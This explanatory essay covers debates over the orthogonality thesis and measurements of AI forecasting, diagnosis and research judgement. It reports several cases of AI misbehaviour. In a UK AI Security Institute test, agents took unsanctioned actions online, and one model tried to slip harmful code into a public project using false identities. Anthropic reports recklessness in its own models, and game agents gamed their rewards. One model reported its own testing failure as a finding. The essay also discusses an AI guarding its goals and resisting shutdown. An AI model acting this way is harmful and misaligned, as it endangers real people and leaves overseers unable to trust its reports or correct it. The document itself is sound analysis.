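Bostrom's defence of the orthogonality thesis treats intelligence as skill with means. His 2014 definition of superintelligence is wider, because it covers virtually all domains, and ethics is plausibly one of them. Müller and Cannon argue that the standard case for AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, switches between these two meanings. They set out the case as follows:

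- Premise 1: Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
- Premise 2: A system could have any goals at all, however intelligent it was.
- Conclusion: Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but the argument fails because "intelligence" means something different in each. Premise 1 is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving given goals. Treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't repair the argument, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for that part.

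Müller and Cannon first try using general intelligence in both premises, which makes premise 2 look false. People sometimes reflect on their goals, in some cases on ethical grounds, then revise them and act accordingly. Someone whose parents had raised him to care only about counting sand could come to see that as a wasted life. Müller and Cannon argue that an intellect far beyond ours should also be able to revise its goals and act on the change. To defend premise 2, one would have to argue that a superintelligence couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't do so, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting on the change.

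Müller and Cannon then read "intelligence" as instrumental intelligence in both premises, which makes premise 1 doubtful. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was superhuman but endangered nobody, because it dealt with nothing beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to work out that it needs electricity, that its opponents have weaknesses and that it can't win if someone turns it off. They consider this ability to step back from a task a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who must keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

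Müller and Cannon therefore doubt that a machine could take a wide enough view to be dangerous without also being able to question its goal. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a much improved AlphaGo. On the standard account, it could work out that it might win by robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. But it could not conclude that winning by good play is more honourable than bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to say the program could have the first two thoughts but not the other two.

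Müller and Cannon consider two ways to defend it. One is to claim that no goal is better than any other, so that a machine reflecting on its goals would have nothing to discover. Anyone who made this claim could call human extinction a bad outcome only by their own values. Müller and Cannon complain that supporters of the standard case have neither stated nor justified such a view. The other is to claim that the machine would recognise what was right but lack the motivation to do it. They accept that this is possible but think it needs a substantial defence of its own.

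Müller and Cannon think highly capable instrumental AI could cause very serious damage if people designed or used it badly. They also acknowledge that they may be wrong about the standard argument.

### How a machine would judge its own goal

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He accepts that a superintelligence could reason about ethics, because the definition requires it. He also accepts that the machine would act on a revised goal, since he defines an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve. He expects the machine to reflect on its final goal at least sometimes, but doubts that reflection would often change that goal.

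His reason is that a machine needs a standard to judge whether one goal is better than another. Suppose an AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It still has its old goal while it does so, so it compares the two by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so the AI keeps its goal. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity, and expects many agents to have a reason to protect their final goals, even if those goals differ widely from one agent to another.

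There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip AI adopts ecosystem preservation as its final goal, and offers it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The paperclip AI accepts because this gives it more paperclips. It ends up with a better final goal without needing any moral insight.

Häggström also answers the complaint about AlphaGo+++ by distinguishing being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought a person can, but greater intelligence would make it less likely to accept false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If an AI values only winning at Go, and killing everyone wouldn't affect its wins, then the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is false when "utility" means whatever the AI values. If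 "utility" means human happiness instead, the AI can agree that the claim is true and still have no motive to stop.

This makes the division between the thoughts less arbitrary. AlphaGo+++ could know both that it will lose if someone turns it off and that people consider murder wrong. If it wants to win, the first fact gives it a reason to act, but the second does so only if people's disapproval would affect its chances of winning.

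The human examples show that some general intelligences revise their goals, but Müller and Cannon need to show that all of them would. People also revise their goals for the worse, so a machine that could become kinder by reflecting might also become crueller. Häggström suggests that our flexibility may be a symptom of confusion about what we want. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung adds that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise.

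Häggström's argument is weaker where it assumes that a machine has a single, stable final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip AI couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips would never have been its final goal. He concedes that this is slightly circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals. He also discusses an intermediate possibility, which Stuart Armstrong pointed out to him, that a machine's goals might change over time and settle on one of a limited number of stable ones. Developers would then have to start the machine with goals close enough to a good stable one.

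Even if everyone agreed with Müller and Cannon that a machine that never questions its goal isn't generally intelligent, the danger could remain. A paperclip-making machine that could outplan every army would be just as dangerous under another name, such as Muehlhauser and Helm's "superoptimizer". To show that the danger isn't real, Müller and Cannon would have to show that no machine could plan that well without also coming to reject a bad goal. This is a claim about how minds work, which a definition of intelligence can't establish.

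### If morality is objective

Step 4 might still be true if morality is objective. Häggström says this would require three things: objective moral truths exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them (a strong form of moral internalism). He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds but gives it some probability, so he thinks it reduces the risk from superintelligence without removing it.

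Philosophers are divided on these questions. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the same people answered both questions, the share who favoured both views could be between about 7% and 41%. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the overlap smaller.

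Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence safe even if it were true. He considers amoralists, people who understand ethical theory very well, perhaps even as professors of moral philosophy, but feel no motivation to act on it. Internalists don't usually deny that such people exist. They say that an amoralist who calls killing wrong isn't making a sincere moral judgement. Similarly, a superintelligence might write that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and internalists would conclude only that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

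His point also affects step 3. If sincere moral judgement requires motivation, a machine that doesn't care about morality is worse than people in at least one domain. It might or might not still count as superintelligent under "virtually all", but the classification wouldn't change what the machine did.

A machine that followed an objective morality could also be dangerous. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's 2014 book in which the correct morality is to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would have a strong reason to convert all matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the superintelligence would use almost all of the accessible universe for this purpose but leave the Milky Way to people.

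### Goals that a machine has to learn

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) offers a more hopeful argument that doesn't start from objective moral truths. He points out that even "make as many paperclips as possible" is too vague to program. Someone would have to decide whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is too small to hold paper. They would also have to decide whether paperclips must be useful, because nobody could use them once the machine had turned all the paper and people into more paperclips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

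Petersen argues that a machine can learn a final goal by aiming for coherence, which means adjusting its goals, plans and beliefs until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed. People do something similar when they start out wanting "a good career" and discover what they mean by it while choosing between jobs. Petersen is responding to an apparent problem with learning a final goal. If a machine changes its goal because the goal fails to meet some standard, that standard seems to be its real final goal, and if there is no standard, the change is arbitrary.

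He then argues that coherence leads a machine to consider others. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's example, in which a woman called Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. To save a little on anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows she will want to cancel on the day, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. Hortense seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference, whereas a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

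For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp boundary between a future self and a separate descendant with the same goal. Petersen thinks a superintelligence would see its makers similarly, as earlier members of the same lineage. It would work out why they wanted paperclips and aim to make useful ones. It would find no sharp boundary between its makers' goals and other people's either, so it would try to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen thinks ethical reasoning is plausibly just this attempt to reconcile goals.

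The early steps are persuasive, and they fit current AI training better than the idea of a goal written out in code. The step from understanding the makers' goals to sharing them is weaker. We know that we like sugar because our ancestors needed the calories, but we still use sweeteners that have none. A machine could likewise know why its makers wanted paperclips without sharing that purpose. It could also have a coherent plan that ignored everyone else's goals. Petersen mentions a related objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, that a perfectly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering.

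Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. His argument needs several plausible claims to all be true, and six independent claims that were each 82% likely would all be true about 30% of the time. He also makes an exception for machines with simple goals. He thinks we would still be in serious trouble if programmers could precisely specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size, and the goal of making such paperclips was enough to produce a superintelligence.

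Dung finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to behave in ways that earn more reward. Developers can train systems to do very well at earning almost any kind of reward, including pointless ones, so a system's skill is not evidence that its goal is worthwhile. Some programs for playing video games have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing as their developers intended.

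Dung leaves open whether this would hold for abilities as broad as a superintelligence's. Perhaps a system can learn to handle a wide range of real tasks only if it learns from certain kinds of reward, which would limit the goals it could have. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to other features of the world depend on each other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a very capable machine would probably also have moral abilities. Dung replies that moral ability still wouldn't guarantee moral motivation.

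### What current models know and do

Language models were already good at predicting and explaining moral judgements several years ago. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is the maximum, between people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and those of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. In 2025 Dillion and another team found that Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o, a later model, as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. These studies measured agreement with average opinion and how good the advice seemed to readers. They don't show that the models could resolve moral questions that people disagree about, or that they would follow their own advice.

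An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about what models do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately runs such tests under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the institute's technical paper, which covers 122 attempts at two test challenges. AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to win over the person who ran it. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm.

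Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute's researchers were unsure how far the model believed it was in a fictional scenario. They also hadn't told the models to stay off the internet. A model that believed the scenario was fictional could have attacked a real person without intending to hurt anyone.

In October AISI published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack. The incident would count against step 4 if the model knew that its target was real and that the attack would do harm, but went ahead anyway. But it may have been mistaken about the target, or it may have given no thought to the harm while it was working, much as people who sincerely condemn careless driving can still drive too fast when they are late.

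Anthropic found signs of both biased reasoning and recklessness when it investigated separate incidents involving its models. The biased reasoning was Claude's tendency to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic describes recklessness as a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Better reasoning might correct the mistake about the internet, but it might also help a reckless model finish its task more effectively.

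None of this can show how a superintelligence would behave. Mythos 5 may have misread its situation, and a much more capable system might read it correctly. That system might then stop the attack, as Müller and Cannon would hope, or carry on because it cared only about the task, as Häggström would expect from a machine with that goal. Companies might also build a superintelligence by methods that shape its motives differently.

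A more informative experiment would take models of increasing ability that had all received the same training in how to behave, and compare them in scenarios they couldn't distinguish from real work. If the more capable models were more likely to refrain from acts they described as harmful, that would support the idea that understanding tends to lead to good conduct. If they were only better at describing the harm, that would support the orthogonality thesis.

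## How good AI judgement is now, and how it is measured

As of the end of 2026, AI systems match or beat trained people at several kinds of judgement that can be checked against events, by computer or against a known answer. They do worse where the only check is the opinion of other experts. Almost all the measurements test judgement about how to reach a goal, because test designers have usually fixed the goal itself.

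### Forecasting

The newest comparison with expert forecasters comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that sets AI programs, or bots, against ten Pro Forecasters chosen for their records on the site. Metaculus merges the ten Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for ten leading bots. On each question the bot team's score is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}\right)$$

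where each $p$ is the probability a team gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. If a merger goes through after the bots gave it 50% and the Pros 60%, the bots score about −18.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average in each round.

| Round | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
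| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score about −0.26 if they gave 59.84% to an event that happened and the Pros gave it 60%. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Scores vary a lot between questions, so this doesn't prove the teams were equal. In spring, the results were compatible with anything from a 4.87-point lead for the Pros to a 2.37-point lead for the bots.

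The best Pros still look stronger individually than the best bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, although luck plays a larger part in a ranking of so many contestants. Using a larger team of bots did not help, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from them overall and ranked above their median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute considers the market questions a better test of human-like skill than the questions it generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, where a machine can do well by looking up a lot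 of past data.

Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared improving machines with a human standard fixed in 2024. Good Judgment works with superforecasters and has an interest in their reputation, but the institute concedes that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time. One respondent in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough AI systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually pass by chance. Metaculus avoids the problem of a fixed standard because its Pros and bots answer the same questions in the same season. It also found no clear difference between the two groups, so the claim that the best AI systems are close to expert teams is fairly well supported.

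The change has been quick enough to alter at least one expert's opinion. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, judged them close to human performance. A bot was leading that summer's Metaculus Cup on 20 August, with the tournament still under way. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.)

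These contests test judgement about what will happen, on questions that somebody else has chosen. They don't test judgement about which outcome to prefer.

### Diagnosis

A doctor making a diagnosis also has to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared how its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians did this with simulated patients before naming a disease. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through each case step by step (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*).

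| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% correct | 36% correct with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% correct | 47% correct |

These figures come from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *의사보다 낫네* (박 [Park], 2026), a Korean news report, adds that there were 304 of the very hard cases and that physicians without textbooks or internet searches got 22% of them right. The system also ordered fewer unnecessary tests, which cut the estimated cost of a diagnosis to between a third and a half of the cost with existing systems.

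Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman called the result an important step towards medical superintelligence. That is hard to assess because the system was compared with generalists. Park cites TechCrunch's objection that in a real hospital, specialists or teams would handle cases this difficult. An outperformance definition requires a machine to beat the best people, and general practitioners are not the best people at diagnosing rare blood disorders. The emergency cases are probably a fairer comparison because generalists see more such patients, and the system still led by 33 percentage points there.

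The study also didn't establish whether patients would be better off, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Microsoft plans further research with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

The goal in each simulated case is to name the one correct diagnosis. A 90-year-old woman may not want the biopsy that would identify her illness, particularly if she would refuse the treatment anyway. Her doctor has to judge how much certainty matters to her, and an accuracy score doesn't measure that judgement.

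### Mathematics

Mathematics makes it easier to separate solving a problem from deciding what to solve and how to approach it, because a computer can check a proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

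Alpöge therefore gave some of the direction, at least early on, and Claude did most of the late work. How much his guidance added is unknown, because there is no comparable attempt by Claude alone. Claude might have wasted months on hopeless approaches without him, or it might have succeeded anyway.

OpenAI came closer to testing a model on its own. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). In October it posted 722 manuscripts by the model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

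The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. It was given only a single prompt, so it had to find approaches and abandon the bad ones without human help, which takes a good deal of judgement about means.

In both cases, people had already decided that the problems were worth solving. Mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years before Claude worked on it. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not whether it was worth proving. Researchers could test direction in mathematics by asking a model to pose new conjectures and seeing which ones mathematicians found fruitful, but this might take decades.

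### Research taste

Research taste is easier to study in machine learning, where researchers get feedback much faster. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides it into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and tests the last two.

The eight tasks included selecting training data for a language model. The researcher, either a human expert or an AI model, described experiments but couldn't write or run the code. Anthropic's AI model Opus 4.8 did that for every researcher, so being a better programmer gave little advantage. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

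Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with experience related to their tasks, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the human standard. The main measure is

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{computing time the model needs to reach it}}$$

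If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before that it took 14 months to double. Their final scores, measured against the expert's score and ignoring computing time, have doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The models are getting much quicker at reaching results that an expert could reach, while the best results they can reach are improving at the old pace. A laboratory short of chips would benefit a lot from the first trend, but one hoping for results beyond what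 its own experts can achieve would care more about the second.

Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to label how original the work was. Among 540 final submissions from 18 models and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts, it found no important component that was new to the research literature. The human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Of their submissions, 20% followed standard recipes, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an invention to improve the results, so the test can't show whether people or models are more inventive.

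The experts did have better judgement about noise. The strongest first repeated an experiment to measure how much its result varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to bundle several training runs together, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

Models did worse at directing research without a clear measure of success. In the main test, researchers could get a score for each attempt, usually within ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn made a second version of four tasks, in which the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts didn't attempt the second version, and they might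 have done worse on it too.

### Work without an answer key

Researchers often have no score to guide them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents under those conditions. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer those questions, and the papers' authors reviewed the results.

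The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the team rejected both papers. The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what went wrong. Its essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. The agents also ran AI reviews of their own work, which raised many of the problems the human reviewers later found, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of one budget unspent.

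Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had already argued against predictions of superintelligence, and the essay acknowledges that their position could have influenced the work. Team members also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on early conclusions. The logs are stronger evidence than the rejections, because dropping a good idea because of bad data is a recognisable mistake whatever the reviewer's tastes.

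The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against the standard it sets for employees. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this is still a failure, because a person would have to find and fix the rest. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

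The next round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work.

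That preference may be the most serious of these weaknesses for a system meant to direct itself. A model that can't pick out the key finding could still get help from a person or choose the best of several drafts, but it has no reason to do either if it rates its own draft as the best.

Epoch's staff wrote the standard and did the grading, so a model could lose marks for not sharing their preferences. For one task, Fable 5.1 drew a graph crammed with information, while an Epoch designer drew a simple one. Most readers would probably prefer the designer's, but someone who needed all the data might not. Mistaking a fault in your own experiment for a discovery, however, is an error whatever your preferences. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports early evidence from another Epoch test, InnovationEval, and also answers no.

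Opus 5.5 beat experts at choosing experiments, yet models do badly at open-ended research. This may be partly because different models took the different tests. The human standards also differed, since the two papers took months of work, while Jaffe and Sherburn's experts could use only 40 hours of computing. But feedback probably matters most. In *TasteVal*, a bad idea soon produces a low score, and the researcher can try another. The agents answering the two papers' questions had to decide for themselves whether a weak result meant a bad idea or bad data, and they were often wrong.

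### People and AI together

Few of these studies compare AI working with people against AI working alone, which is the comparison the uplift formula requires. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found that, on average, people and AI working together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better, perhaps because people didn't know when to defer to it. The AI systems in those experiments were far weaker than today's.

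*TasteVal*, a newer study, compared human experts directing an AI coder with another AI directing the same coder. With Opus 5.5 directing it, the coder reached the experts' level in less than half the computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test Opus 5.5 and an expert working together. If the models' weakness in dealing with noise also applies to Opus 5.5, an expert who insisted on repeating experiments might well improve its results, even though the model does better than the expert when each directs the coder alone.

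At Epoch, the value of human help depends on the task. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from its test and now partly automates it. People may add almost nothing to these charts, but an employee still has to correct the model's work on the remaining tasks, such as research articles, before anyone can use it.

A forecast credited to "AI alone" can also include uncounted human judgement. On ForecastBench's market questions, a system has access to the market's current price, which already combines traders' opinions. A system that did little more than copy that price would get a respectable score.

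### Who set the goal

The table lists who decided what each test was about, and how anyone could tell who had done well.

| Test | Who set the goal | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament | Metaculus, by choosing the questions | Events |
| Microsoft's diagnosis study | Microsoft, by choosing the cases | A known diagnosis |
| OpenAI's mathematics release | The people who posed the problems | A valid proof |
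| *TasteVal* | Jaffe and Sherburn | A score on hidden test data |
| Open-ended AI research | The authors of the two papers | The same authors' opinion |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Epoch | Epoch's grading |

None of the tests required a model to decide whether the goal was a good one. The last two come closest, because a researcher who picks out the key finding is also deciding what readers ought to care about. A model that picks a different finding may have misunderstood the evidence, or understood it and prioritised something else. It would lose marks under Epoch's grading in either case.

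Dillion and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with a newspaper's ethics columnist dealt with ends more directly, but it measured which advice readers approved of. In a more modest experiment, researchers could test for consistency by describing the city's choice between parks and roads in different ways, once as a cut to the parks and once as extra money for the roads, and checking whether a model weighed the two goals the same way each time. If the weights changed with the wording, the model would be a poor guide to what the city should want. Consistency is necessary but not sufficient, because a consistent model might still value parks far less than the residents do.

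## How the choice of definition changes the forecast date

People who agree about how good AI is today can still disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive, because they are forecasting different events. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The answers depended heavily on the wording of the question.

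Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that somebody could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

These dates are hard to reconcile because a job consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Slow adoption can't explain the difference, since both questions were about what would be feasible rather than what employers would do. Grace and colleagues could not say what caused it. One guess is that respondents took "task" to mean work that somebody has already defined, while "occupation" made them think of everything else a surgeon or a manager does, including deciding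 what needs doing. If so, part of the 69-year gap is the time respondents thought machines would need to take over direction and judgement.

The dates themselves are now mainly of historical interest. In the one year since the previous survey, they had moved from 2060 to 2047 and from 2164 to 2116.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

More recent forecasts often use narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, defines some of its milestones by choices an AI company might face. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a company as having an Automated Coder when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

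In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focus on two more demanding milestones. Roughly, a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so the term amounts to an outperformance definition of superintelligence.

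A company could reach any of these milestones while people were still useful. Suppose the best human researchers, working without AI, would make one unit of progress a month, automated researchers alone would make three, and both together would make five. The company has a Superhuman AI Researcher, because three is more than one. But firing the people would cut progress from five units to three, a loss of 40%, so the system would fail the human-obsolescence test. Someone using that test would forecast a later date even if they accepted every number in the example.

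The Superhuman AI Researcher depends heavily on research taste. Once AI can write the code, a laboratory can think of many more experiments than it has chips to run, so its progress depends more on which ones it picks. When Lifland and colleagues fit their main model to recent evidence, it typically puts AI's research taste in September 2026 at the level of a median researcher. Their simplest method extends recent progress in a straight line from that level.

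This is judgement about how to reach a goal, since the company has already decided that it wants more capable AI. The straight line is most believable for experiments that produce a score quickly, where the best model already beats human experts in *TasteVal*. It is less believable for open-ended research, in which agents have dropped good ideas because of bad data. A company that automated only the quickly scored experiments might still want its human researchers back.

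### The November 2026 update

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. From the same evidence, they are therefore less confident about the milestone that covers nearly all tasks than about the one that covers AI research.

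In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast dates were the earliest in the group, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

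Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Main model, fitted to a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
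| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's effect on research for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Growth in how much staff say AI increases their output | Mid-2028 |

These methods give dates more than a year apart for the same milestone, so definitions explain only part of the uncertainty. The methods also share some evidence, so their rough agreement on 2027 is weaker support than five independent estimates would be.

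Outsiders can't check much of that evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises METR's conclusion that no observed bottleneck or strong diminishing return would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) METR's conclusion is a reason to take the early dates seriously, but a bottleneck might appear only once progress is faster.

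The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026). That looks close to the AI Futures Project's dates, but the forecasts agree only if both groups mean the same kind of system. "Superhuman AI" could describe a system that dominates AI research or one that dominates nearly everything.

### How METR measures time horizons

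Many forecasts of this kind use time horizons, which rate an AI model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon means that the model should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may finish much sooner. METR mostly estimates the human times by paying professionals to do the tasks. These professionals are new to each project, so someone who already knew it would often need less time.

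METR (2026) has modelled a system's chance of success $p$ at a task as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The same formula gives an 80% horizon of

$$h \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

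If $\beta$ is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. A model that succeeds 50% of the time at 27-hour tasks would then succeed 80% of the time only at tasks of about 2.7 hours. Forecasters who require different levels of reliability can therefore differ by a factor of ten on the same model's horizon.

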